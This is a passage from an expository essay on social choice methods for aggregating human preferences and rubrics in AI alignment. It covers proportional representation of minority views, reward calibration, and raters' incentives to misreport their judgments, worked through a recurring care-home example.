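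Scoring each criterion separately can produce a result that everyone rejects. In an example from List and Pettit, a conclusion requires three conditions, and each of three people accepts a different two. Each condition then has majority support, although nobody accepts the conclusion. If three people writing a rubric disagreed this way about the conditions for refusal, the chatbot would refuse a request that all three wanted it to answer.

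If the conditions have correct answers, the choice between scoring by criterion and scoring by verdict also affects accuracy. Suppose each author judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently. When both conditions hold, scoring by criterion correctly refuses 80% of requests and scoring by verdict refuses 70%. When only one holds, scoring by criterion wrongly refuses 9% and scoring by verdict 7%. Scoring by criterion therefore seems better for questions such as whether a chemical is dangerous, where missing a real danger does serious harm. It is harder to defend when the authors disagree about what counts as a legitimate use.

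List and Pettit describe other solutions. The group can give one person the authority to decide, or its members can talk until their views converge. Their views need only converge enough that the members can stand in one line where, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the middle person on every question, so its judgments are consistent because that person's are.

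A plain weighted sum avoids the conflict in a different way. If the authors agree on the weights, the reward is the same whether we average their verdicts on each criterion and then add, or add up each author's score and then average. The two methods can give different rewards once a criterion counts only in combination with another. In the table, the average verdict on each condition is 2/3, and multiplying the two gives 4/9, but only 1/3 of the authors think that both hold. The vetoes and groups that limit compensation therefore bring back the discursive dilemma.

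### Who settles what the rubric leaves open?

General principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" usually come without weights or a rule for conflicts, so somebody has to choose between two answers when the principles conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare this latitude to the discretion of judges in court and measure it in two public datasets of safety comparisons, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier public consultation and had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair, if either, each principle favoured.

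The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed on an answer or favored neither, and when they favored neither, the choice was entirely up to the rater. Where the principles agreed, human raters still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in the first dataset and 14.4% in the second. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) would instead attribute them to raters misreading or ignoring the principles, so that the written standard differs from the one enforced. Both descriptions seem too harsh, because the datasets' creators hadn't given the raters this list of principles. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge.

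Conflicts between principles are more informative. The team treated each conflict as a match between two principles, with the rater's choice deciding the winner, and estimated each principle's strength from the results, much as the Bradley–Terry model fits rewards to answers. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked high, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low. No principle won every time, so the raters weren't applying strict priorities.

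Two reward models that the team trained on these choices put only 14% and 21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the raters. For two small language models that they then trained with those rewards, the figures were 71% and 44%, slightly worse than before training. The reward models had picked up how people traded the principles, but that didn't carry over to the policy. (The team asked the policies which of two answers was better and didn't examine what they wrote, so their behaviour towards users may have been closer to the raters' priorities.)

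Buyl and colleagues also quote Anthropic's explanation that, with an earlier constitution, the model drew one principle from the list for each comparison. A random draw then settles any conflict, so the number of principles on each side acts as that side's weight. If three of five relevant principles favour N, N wins about 60% of the time, and adding a paraphrase of one of those three raises its share to 67%.

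Models also settle conflicts without saying so. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) studied how they respond to conflicting instructions that carry equal authority. One judge model classified 47% of responses as dominated by one instruction, 29% as compromises, 22% as keeping the two instructions separate and 2% as refusals. More than half of the compromises were closer to one side than the other.

A detailed rubric leaves less open, but the judge must still decide borderline cases. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judge models on 2,793 criterion verdicts about research reports. They agreed on 78.5% of verdicts overall and only slightly more, 80.8%, on core criteria. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that forcing a verdict in borderline cases leaves the moral judgment to the model while making the verdict seem to follow from the rubric. Scoring with one overall verdict, which did well in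 the experiments above, leaves even more to the judge, because it then chooses the trade-offs too. Using a panel of judge models helps only partly, because their errors are correlated, as Kohli found.

Expert authors appear to agree much more, but the evidence comes from experts reviewing criteria, not writing them independently. For *PRBench* (2025), professionals in law and finance wrote criteria with weights from −10 to 10, and a second expert accepted 93.9% of them. Accepting a colleague's criterion is easier than coming up with the same one, and the figure doesn't show whether the second expert would have omitted many of the criteria or added others.

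*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives a better idea of how much a good author can leave out of a rubric. Zhu and Lazar re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had written rubrics for moral dilemmas, and had language models write rubrics for the same cases. Three leading models' rubrics captured 84 to 89% of the philosophers' content. Those of a model with only three billion parameters captured 81%, so the test may be lenient. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, considerations found only in the models' rubrics still outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by 2.26 to 1.

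The wording of the philosophers' criteria also affected models' scores. About 44% of their rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those rubrics to follow the rule raised scores by 18.4 points on average. By comparison, the three leading models had been within 4 points of each other on a sample of the original rubrics. Two careful experts could therefore write quite different rubrics for the care-home question without either making a mistake, and the developer would have to decide whose criteria to use.

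## Can a model give minority views their proportionate share?

A developer who can't decide whose judgments to use could give each view a share of the model's answers that matches its share of the people. Standard reward learning doesn't do this, and neither does Nash learning, which trains a model directly on comparisons. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and 50.1% of raters prefer P while 49.9% prefer N. Without a drift penalty, both methods produce a model that always answers P. If 0.2% of the raters switched from P to N, both would produce a model that always answers N. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) open *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* with a similar near-tie. They object that half the population has no influence on the model's answers and that a small change in opinion reverses them completely.

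A drift penalty makes a model vary its answers, but not in proportion to how many people hold each view. In the care-home profile, 51 of the 100 raters rank P (permissible) first, 49 rank N (both sides) first and nobody ranks D (wrong) first. With β at 1 and a starting model that gives the three answers equally often, standard training produces a model that answers N 58% of the time, P 29% and D 13%.

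### Finding the shares in pairwise data

Kim and colleagues sort raters by their favourite answer. If w(y) is the share of raters whose favourite is y, *population-proportional alignment* requires that

π(y) ≥ a · w(y) for every answer y

for some a greater than zero, which may depend on the profile. At a = 1 every group gets its full share of the answers, and at a = 0.5 every group gets at least half of it.

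Random dictatorship, which draws one rater and gives that rater's favourite answer, achieves a = 1 (and gives raters no reason to misreport). But it needs to know people's favourites, and pairwise comparisons don't always reveal them. Here are two populations, adapted from an example in the paper:

- One third rank P, N, D in that order, one third rank N, P, D, and one third rank D, P, N.
- Two-thirds rank P, N, D, and one third rank D, N, P.

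In both populations, two-thirds of raters prefer P to N, two-thirds prefer P to D, and two-thirds prefer N to D. Yet a third of raters in the first population like N best, while nobody in the second does.

The comparisons do put a ceiling on each share. Raters whose favourite is y choose it over every rival, so y can't be the favourite of more people than choose it against its toughest rival. Call that lowest win rate u(y). For the care home it is easy to read off:

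| Answer | Win rates | Ceiling u |
|---|---|---|
| P | 51% against N, 51% against D | 0.51 |
| N | 49% against P, 100% against D | 0.49 |
| D | 49% against P, 0% against N | 0 |

The ceilings add up to 1, and so do the true shares, so each share must equal its ceiling.

When the ceilings add up to more than 1, the true shares stay uncertain. Kim and colleagues then give each answer a probability in proportion to its ceiling:

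π(y) = u(y) / (sum of all the ceilings)

For the care home, this gives P 51% of the time and N 49%. For both populations above, the ceilings are 2/3 for P and 1/3 each for N and D, so the policy gives P half the time and N and D a quarter each. Every group in either population gets at least three-quarters of its share. In general, every group gets at least a fraction a = 1 / (sum of the ceilings) of its share, and a developer can compute a without knowing who the groups are.

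The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. Suppose ten answers all tie, 50 to 50 in every pair, so the method gives each of them 10%. If half the raters rank one of those answers first and the other half rank it last, the first half gets only a fifth of its 50% share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method using pairwise data can always guarantee a group more than 2/M of its share. The ceilings also rely on raters following firm rankings. If P is everyone's favourite but raters carelessly choose it only 90% of the time, the ceiling is 0.9 instead of 1.

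The rule also respects unanimity, and moving an answer up in someone's ranking never makes the model give it less often. A group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its rankings, so no group can make the model always give its favourite answer unless the group is the whole population.

A rule can't both be proportional and always choose the Condorcet winner, because with two answers the winner would get all the probability. Kim and colleagues allow intermediate settings by multiplying each u(y) by e^(s · u(y)) before the division. At s = 0 the rule is proportional. At s = 100 the care-home policy gives P 88% of the time, and as s grows further P's probability approaches 100%.

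In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, recommendations from standard reward learning beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons. But a was 0, so the fans of at least one film got no share of the recommendations. The proportional rule raised a to 0.49, with a lower win rate of 60%.

The results for language models are much weaker. The team trained a small Qwen model on simulated people's favourites among ten colours and got a = 0.09, compared with 0 for direct preference optimisation. A model that named every colour equally often would have scored at least 0.10. In a test on ordinary instructions, the simulated raters formed two groups, split 80 to 20, for which a should be 1 in theory. The trained model reached 0.14 when the groups differed in expertise and 0.50 when they differed in style, compared with 0.13 and 0.38 for direct preference optimisation. The team says these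 measurements were noisy because it used another model to judge which group an answer suited.

### Electing the criteria of a rubric

A developer can also apply proportionality earlier, when choosing a rubric's criteria. Suppose 100 people help write ten criteria for answers to the care-home question. Sixty approve the same ten criteria about the parent's liberty, such as "asks what the parent wants". The other 40 approve ten about safety, such as "asks about recent falls". Picking ten criteria from these twenty is like electing a committee of ten, which voting theorists have studied closely. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes their informal aim as letting x% of the voters decide on x% of the committee.

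Taking the ten criteria with the most approvals fails because all ten are about liberty. A filter that keeps whatever a majority approves fails in the same way. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026) gives a similar example, in which 40% of voters end up with nobody on a committee of five. The Chamberlin–Courant rule goes to the other extreme by maximising the number of voters who have at least one approved candidate on the committee. For the rubric, it would score nine criteria about safety and one about liberty as highly as a proportional mix.

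*Proportional approval voting*, which Thiele proposed in the late nineteenth century, lies between them. A voter who approves r members of the committee adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r to its score, so each further success counts for less. The committee with the highest total wins:

| Liberty criteria | Safety criteria | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 3 | 228.9 |
| 6 | 4 | **230.3** |
| 5 | 5 | 228.3 |

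Replacing the fourth safety criterion with a seventh liberty criterion would add 60/7, or about 8.6 points, but subtract 40/4, or 10 points.

When the groups overlap, each group's proportionate share is harder to define. With n voters and k places, a group can claim one place if it has at least n/k members who all approve the same candidate. *Justified representation* requires that at least one member of every such group approves somebody on the committee. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) sets out this condition and stronger versions of it. For the rubric, any ten people who agree on a criterion can claim a place. Justified representation is a weak condition, since nine liberty criteria and one safety criterion meet it.

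A stronger condition, EJR+, lets larger groups claim proportionally more places. If at least ℓ · n/k voters all approve a candidate who was left out, at least one of them must approve ℓ or more members of the committee. The 40 can claim four places and the 60 can claim six, so only the 6–4 split passes. The highest-scoring committee under Thiele's rule always passes, however the approvals overlap, so a committee that meets the condition always exists.

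Collecting approvals for every possible criterion would be tedious. Connor (2026), in *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback*, shows that objections can replace them. The developer proposes a rubric, and a group that is too poorly represented for its size names a missing criterion that all its members approve. The developer keeps that criterion in every later draft. If the first draft has ten liberty criteria, four objections from the 40 lead to the 6–4 split. Connor proves that at most k drafts of a rubric with k criteria are rejected, regardless of how many people or possible criteria there are. This bound applies to a condition slightly weaker than EJR+, one that counts the criteria that at least one member of the group approves. For EJR+, Connor's bound for ten criteria is 293 rejected drafts. Both results assume that people object honestly and don't change their minds.

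Current practice is closer to the majority filter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, several models each write a rubric for the same question, and another model merges them and is instructed to keep only what most of the drafts include. The questions are about images, and most have a correct answer, so dropping a criterion that only one model included is probably a good way to remove mistakes. If people with different moral views had written the drafts, the same instruction would remove the minority's criteria.

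Even a proportional rubric doesn't produce proportional answers. If six of ten equally weighted criteria are about liberty and four are about safety, an answer that meets all the liberty criteria and none of the safety criteria scores 0.6 and the reverse scores 0.4, so training always favours the first. The minority's four safety criteria can still help a compromise. An answer that meets four liberty criteria and three safety criteria scores 0.7, which beats both. Without the safety criteria, it would lose to the answer that ignored safety.

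Leaving out the weights is no better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave judge models conflicting criteria without saying how to resolve the conflict, and found that models that don't reason before answering apply a majority rule they were never given. Such a judge would favor the six criteria over the four.

Rubrics also get shortened, which can upset the balance again. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this problem, in which someone picks a few benchmark metrics from a large set and each metric ranks the same models. One of its conditions requires that if 23 of 100 metrics rank a model first, at least two of the chosen metrics must too, at a rate of one place for every ten metrics. The condition applies at every rank. Meeting it can take more than ten metrics, but a simple algorithm never needs more than roughly ten times the logarithm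 of the number of models. With criteria in place of metrics and answers in place of models, the condition would stop an editor from cutting every criterion that supports one side's answer.

### Several rewards instead of one

A developer can make the answers themselves proportional by training several reward models and a policy for each. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward model a weight and call the set *pairwise calibrated* if the weights match how raters split on pairs of answers. If 70% of raters prefer answer y to answer z, the models that score y higher should have 70% of the total weight.

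Two rewards are enough to reproduce all three of the care home's comparisons exactly. One ranks P, N, D and has a weight of 0.51, and the other ranks N, D, P and has a weight of 0.49. The single Bradley–Terry reward, by contrast, predicted that 67% of raters would prefer N to P. The developer can pick one of the two policies at random for each conversation, let the user choose, or show both answers side by side.

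Finding a perfectly calibrated set of rewards is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known win rates. Approximate calibration needs few rewards. If each of k rewards copies the preferences of one randomly drawn rater, then on a pair where a share p of the population prefers one answer, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So 25 rewards are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points or less, however large the population is.

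Nobody observes complete preferences, so the team builds the set of rewards step by step. It fits the first reward to the share of raters who chose each answer, fits the next to the remaining error, adjusts the weights, and repeats. This requires several raters per comparison, but not their identities. On four datasets, two to four rewards predicted the shares on new prompts better than any single reward could, and the gains faded after about six rewards.

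That comparison treats the single reward as predicting a unanimous vote on every pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can predict a 51–49 split, and the team doesn't report beating those predictions. The experiment does show that the rewards differ, since they ranked the same 100 answers quite differently. The team didn't train full policies on these rewards.

Calibration on pairs also does not determine how many people rank each option first. The two populations described earlier produce identical comparisons, so a set of rewards copied from either is perfectly calibrated for both. If the developer copies the second population but the first is the real one, the model never gives N, which a third of the people rank first.

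### When people's rewards have different scales

Some systems act over many steps instead of writing one answer, and several people may each have their own reward for what the system does. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that adding up these rewards again raises the problem of private scales, because observing someone's behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of their reward.

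One solution is to measure how good a policy is for someone by the fraction of all possible policies that it beats by that person's standards. Doubling someone's rewards doesn't change this fraction. Rules from voting theory then carry over, including the *proportional veto core*, the idea that x% of people should be able to veto x% of the options. Sixty per cent of the people can block a policy if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set contains more than 40% of the possible policies.

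For the care-home question, a policy is any mix of P, N and D. Always answering P is the worst mix for the 49 who rank it last, so they can block it. The 51 can block always answering N only if they prefer at least 49% of all mixes to it. Suppose they value P at 1, N at 0.9 and D at 0. Then they prefer only 10% of mixes to N and cannot block it. If they valued N at only 0.1, they would prefer 90% of mixes to it and could block it. No policy of always giving the same answer would then be left, only mixtures. The result therefore depends on how much N disappoints the 51, judged on their own scale, and the rule doesn't require comparing their feelings with anyone else's.

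The algorithm lets each person in turn strike out an equal share of the possible policies, starting with those they like least, and some policy always survives. Alamdari and colleagues also look for the policy whose lowest ranking by any person is as high as possible. They prove that there is always a policy that is at least as good for everyone as 37% of the alternatives, and often far better.

They tested these rules on a simulation in which an inspector watches five warehouses, one at a time, and each of five people cares about a different one. The policy with the highest total reward almost ignored one person. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.29 for maximising the minimum reward and 0.02 for both their own fairness rule and a version of Borda. They had given the five people rewards on randomly different scales, which sums and minimums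 can't handle, so the result illustrates the problem more than it measures how common it is. The simulation also had only 243 states, whereas nobody can measure the fraction of all possible language-model policies that a given one beats.

Maximising the product of people's utilities is another way to get proportional shares without a common unit. If 60 people value only one answer and 40 value only another, the product is highest when the policy gives the first answer 60% of the time. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), a policy trained this way on a toy language stayed in the *core*, where no group could do better for all its members using only its proportionate share of the probability. As opinions grew more polarised, it became easy for a group to do better in this way than under a policy that maximised the sum of utilities.

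Maximising the product can also produce a good compromise. If the 51 value N at 0.9 and the 49 value it at 1, this rule selects N every time. A rule that counts only favourites would still split the answers 51–49, which would benefit the 51 very little and give the 49 an answer they consider worthless about half the time.

### One reward for each person

With enough rewards, each user has their own and nobody is outvoted. Park and colleagues show how to do this when each person supplies few comparisons. As in *SharedRep-RLHF*, everyone's data train a common set of features, but each person, rather than each group, has a few weights applied to those features. If even those weights are too much to learn for each person, the method uses groups of similar people instead.

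Like the group-based policies described earlier, personal rewards can give all users the answer they want, which random sampling can't. If the care-home model answers P 51% of the time and N 49%, and users are split like the raters, a user gets their favourite answer 50.02% of the time on average. Always answering P would give 51%, so sampling changes which users get their favourite answer without satisfying more of them. Halpern and colleagues still keep their sets of rewards small on purpose, partly because they worry that extreme personalisation creates echo chambers.

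### Should every view get its share?

Suppose 3% of raters favour a fourth answer, which advises the user to tell the parent that the move is a short holiday. A proportional model would give that advice in 30,000 of every million such conversations. Most people would think it had served those users badly and their parents even worse. In a parliament, a small party with a few seats still has to persuade other members before its policies take effect, but a proportional model gives some users the minority's advice without that check.

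The usual reply is to set limits first and give a proportionate share only to views within them. Halpern and colleagues define an outlier as a reward that disagrees with the population much more often than the best available reward does, and prove that removing outliers doesn't necessarily ruin calibration. The guarantee is loose, since one version of the theorem allows a typical error of 10 points to rise to 60. The definition also measures distance from the majority, so a thoughtful minority view could count as an outlier while a popular prejudice would not. A written list of unacceptable answers would avoid that problem, but someone would have to decide what goes on it. Halpern and colleagues also say that calibration may be inappropriate for highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

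A minority view doesn't merit a proportional share if it is a factual error. If 10% of raters think antibiotics cure flu, that is no reason for a chatbot to say so in 10% of its answers. All the methods above use only raters' choices, so they can't distinguish factual errors from differences in values. A developer would have to settle the factual part of a dispute separately, for example by correcting the answers before raters compare them.

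Personal rewards raise a different problem, because the user isn't the only person with something at stake. The parent who will have to move never gave the chatbot any feedback. A reward trained on the user's reactions may favor answers that say the move is fine, and it has no term for the parent's wishes. The developer could apply some rules to everyone's model, whatever the user prefers, or collect judgments from the people an answer affects as well as from those who ask for it, as policy aggregation would allow. With either remedy, the developer still has to decide how much the parent should count.

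Some of these difficulties ease if the shares apply across many questions instead of within each one. The model could then give every user the same answer to the same question, while each camp wins on some questions. Thiele's arithmetic also works here, with each dispute going to the camp that has the higher score, which is its size divided by one more than the number of disputes it has already won. If ten disputes divide people into the same camps of 60 and 40, the larger camp wins the first, the smaller camp wins the second (by 40 to 30), and after all ten the larger camp has won six and the smaller four. Under majority rule, the larger camp would win all ten. A developer could also restrict this method to questions on which both answers are acceptable, which would avoid the bad advice about the holiday.

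Taking turns works best when the same people care about all the questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a parent's care gains nothing if their side wins on school uniforms. The order of turns matters because a group might win the disputes it cares about least, and avoiding that requires knowing how strongly people feel. Someone must also decide what counts as one question. If the developer splits the care-home question into separate questions about dementia, falls and loneliness, it takes up three of the ten turns.

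## Can raters gain by misreporting their judgments?

All the methods so far assume that raters report their true judgments. In the care-home profile, 51 of the 100 raters rank P (permissible) first, N (both sides) second and D (wrong) last, while 49 rank N first, D second and P last. A standard reward model ranks answers by Borda score, which here gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. N wins with 149 points, against 102 for P and 49 for D.

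Now suppose the 51 claim to rank P first, D second and N last. P still has 102 points, but D now has 100 and N has 98, so the 51 get their favourite answer. They only need to lie when a comparison pairs D with N, by picking D.

The plan needs coordination, since P wins outright only if at least 48 of the 51 take part. It is also risky, because if three of the 49 respond by putting D above N, D wins by 103 points to 102, and all 100 raters get an answer they like less than N.

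Rubric authors can similarly exaggerate weights. Suppose three authors each divide 10 points between a criterion about the parent's liberty and one about safety, and the developer averages their answers. They think safety deserves 2, 4 and 6 points, so honest answers give it 4. If the third author claims 10 instead of 6, safety gets 5.3, which is closer to what that author wants. The first author then has a reason to claim 0, and the weights depend on how willing each author is to exaggerate.

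Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups that each submit a whole reward function to a developer, who maximises the total reported reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They prove that if a group gives every answer some positive value but doesn't value them all equally, it always gains by understating the value of its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report.

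### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that hardly any voting rule is. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single answer from any set of rankings, where at least three different answers can win. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed person's favourite always wins. (With only two answers, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the answer you like less.)

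A language model can give different answers on different occasions, so it can also follow a rule that outputs a lottery over answers. Gibbard extended the result to these rules in 1977. Such a rule is strategyproof if nobody can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a probability mix of simpler rules, each of which either depends on one person's ranking alone or only ever chooses between two fixed answers. If the rule must also respect unanimity, it has to be a random dictatorship.

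Giving up unanimity allows other rules. One such rule draws two of the three care-home answers at random and gives whichever one a randomly drawn rater prefers. Each answer's chance is then proportional to its Borda score: 50% for N, 34% for P and 16% for D. If the 51 lie by ranking D above N, P stays at 34%, N falls to 33% and D rises to 33%, so lying only leaves them worse off. But even with honest raters, the model gives D 16% of the time, although everyone prefers N to D.

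### What one dishonest rater can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to reward learning. They assume that each rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and that a dishonest rater labels comparisons as if using different weights.

In their simplest example, one rater, Ann, cares only about liberty, and the other, Ben, cares only about safety. Answer A scores ½ for liberty and ½ for safety, while answer B scores ¾ for liberty and 0 for safety. If both report honestly, A wins by a total of 1 to ¾. If Ann pretends to dislike safety as much as she likes liberty, her reported reward for A falls to 0, A's total falls to ½, and B wins. Ann's true reward rises from ½ to ¾, and Ben's falls from ½ to 0. In a variant where Ben cares about both features, the same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF,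 which trains for the worst-off group, because it makes Ann appear worse off than Ben under A.

A single rater can also do almost unlimited damage. Suppose ten raters care mildly about one feature, together value answer A at 1, and find answer B worthless. An eleventh rater values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B also has plenty of another feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater pretends to care about that feature ten times as strongly as any of the others cares about theirs, B narrowly wins, and total welfare falls from 1 to 0.01. This works only if one rater can claim much stronger feelings than everyone else. A cap on each rater's influence would prevent it, but would also give too little weight to people who really do have more at stake.

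Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, a method that rules out every such lie (a strategyproof method) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. For methods that don't use randomness, this bound follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves dictatorship as the only candidate. The dictator's favourite answer may be worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to anyone else, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to everybody.

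For methods that randomise, the proof uses Gibbard's extension:

- Give each rater a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. Let everyone share the same second choice, worth just under 1 to each of them. The second choice then has a total value of nearly k.
- Rules that follow one person pick that person's favourite, which has a total value of about 1.
- Rules that choose between two fixed answers might happen to include the shared second choice. But if there are many answers that could have been the second choice, at least one of them is almost never picked, and the proof uses that one.

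So the worst case occurs when everybody would accept a compromise that is nobody's favourite. The care home case is milder because N is the favourite of 49 raters. If the other 51 value P at 1 and N at 0.9, while the 49 value P at 0 and N at 1, random dictatorship achieves 76% of the best possible total, compared with the lower bound of 1% for 100 raters.

### Taking the median

The developer could have avoided the problem with the rubric authors by taking the median of their answers. The median of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, and the third author can't raise it, because claiming 10 leaves the median at 4 and claiming less than 4 lowers it.

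Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this principle. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, takes the median weight for each feature, and looks for the policy with the highest reward under those medians. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method uses a range of plausible weights for each rater and scores a policy by the least favourable medians those ranges allow.

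The method also assumes that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The best policy then maximizes each feature with a positive median weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof. But the developer has to estimate them, and an error can flip a sign, which leaves a small incentive to lie. The possible gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve this limit.

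The loss of welfare has a similar bound, of order √(d/k) + k · √(d/n). It vanishes as the number of raters, k, grows, provided that the number of comparisons per rater, n, grows faster than k².

The assumption about features looks doubtful for moral questions. No answer about the care home can both be as neutral as possible and give the clearest possible verdict. The convergence result is also flawed, because its proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows. This is true if raters' weights are spread symmetrically, which the sign estimator also requires. But if 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +2, the average is +0.2 and the median stays near −1 however many raters there are.

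### Voting on one choice at a time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave estimation aside and ask how to combine people's weights once they have reported them. They treat a model's work as a long series of choices between two answers, and summarise it in an *impact vector*:

impact = average over all choices of (chance of picking the first answer − ½) · (first answer's features − second answer's features)

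Suppose there are two features, liberty and safety, and two choices. In one choice, the first answer scores 4 higher on liberty and 2 lower on safety than the second, and the model picks it 75% of the time. This contributes ¼ · (4, −2) = (1, −0.5). In the other choice, the first answer scores 1 lower on liberty and 3 higher on safety, and the model always picks it. This contributes ½ · (−1, 3) = (−0.5, 1.5). The impact is the average of the two contributions, (0.25, 0.5).

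A person's welfare is the sum of the model's impact on each value multiplied by the weight they give that value, measured against a model that tosses a coin for every choice. If the impact is 0.25 on liberty and 0.5 on safety, someone with weights of 2 for liberty and 1 for safety gets 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. The set of possible impacts is convex, so any average of two possible impacts is also possible. This reduces a complicated question about model parameters to a linear optimisation problem.

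It also leads to a family of strategyproof rules. People vote on each choice separately, and the rule must only ensure that an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to win and that a unanimous answer always wins. Each person's welfare is then a sum with one term per choice. A false vote affects only the term for that choice and can never raise it. People also can't exaggerate, because a vote shows which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

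This also explains why the lie about N and D worked. The reward model used the answers about N and D to score N, then used that score to choose between N and P. If people vote on each pair separately, a false vote for D over N affects only the choice between those two.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard reward learning is strategyproof when raters never waver and the model is given the same mix of choices as the raters and picks each answer with its Bradley–Terry probability. For the care home, such a model gives N 50% of the time, P 34% and D 16%, just like the lottery described earlier. But developers usually train the policy to maximize reward, which brings back the incentive to lie. Noise in raters' choices also brings it back, because a reward model infers stronger preferences from more consistent choices, so a rater gains by choosing more consistently than their true preferences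 would lead them to.

Random dictatorship belongs to the same family and gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. Except in borderline cases, a single set of parameters gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing a person at random, because the model's own randomness replaces the draw. Random dictatorship was the only rule left in Gibbard's theorem with unanimity, but other rules remain here because assuming that utility is a weighted sum of features excludes many possible preferences.

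### What strategyproofness costs on real data

Still, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. This happens when a few people feel strongly about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite, because the draw doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels.

The team then calculated the loss for four sets of real choices: which patient should get a kidney, which chatbot answer is better, who should receive donated food, and whom a self-driving car should spare (the Moral Machine dataset). The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a choice. The last column gives the share of correct predictions the fitted weights made on choices not used in the fitting.

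| Dataset | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Majority margin | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The losses are much smaller than the 1/k bound might suggest. For the 2,387 people in the chatbot data, 1/k is 0.04%, but random dictatorship kept 74% of the best possible welfare. This comparison is rough because the two papers measure welfare from different zero points. Both figures can hold because the bound describes the worst possible population. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features count in someone's favour and differed over how much.

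The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable because its weights predict only 60% of choices and so contain a lot of error, which can make people look more divided than they are. The calculations also assume that everyone reports honestly, so they show what is lost by using a strategyproof rule but not how much lying it would prevent.

The same framework lets a developer limit harm by maximising total welfare subject to a floor, such as requiring that nobody be worse off than if the model tossed coins. A floor for a group applies to the group's average welfare rather than each member's. Each floor is a linear constraint, and the solution gives extra weight to exactly those people or groups who would otherwise fall below it.

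In the chatbot data, maximising total welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than coin tosses did. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because a small number of people had floors that were hard to meet. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that the floors are strategyproof, and they probably aren't, because maximising the minimum is a special case of them and Ann's lie exploits it.

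### Capping what a group can gain

A developer could tolerate some lying as long as no group gains too much from it. Kim and colleagues call this *population-bounded manipulability*. If a share w of raters has the same favourite, lying must not raise that answer's probability above

γ₁ · w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1

Unlike strategyproofness, this condition allows people to gain by lying. Random dictatorship meets its strictest form, γ₁ = 1. The previous section's limit of (1 + w)/2 for Kim and colleagues' proportional rule corresponds to γ₁ = ½. A more exact limit for that rule is u / (u + 1 − w), where u is the answer's lowest win rate.

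In the example with three equal camps, the rule gave P half of the time and N and D a quarter each. The camps rank the answers P, N, D; N, P, D; and D, P, N. If N's supporters pretend to rank P last, each answer gets a third. This raises N from 25% to 33%, which benefits its supporters if they value P less than the average of their values for D and N. The limit for N is also a third, so no other lie would raise its share further. In the original care-home profile, the limits are 51% for P and 49% for N, which honest reports already give them.

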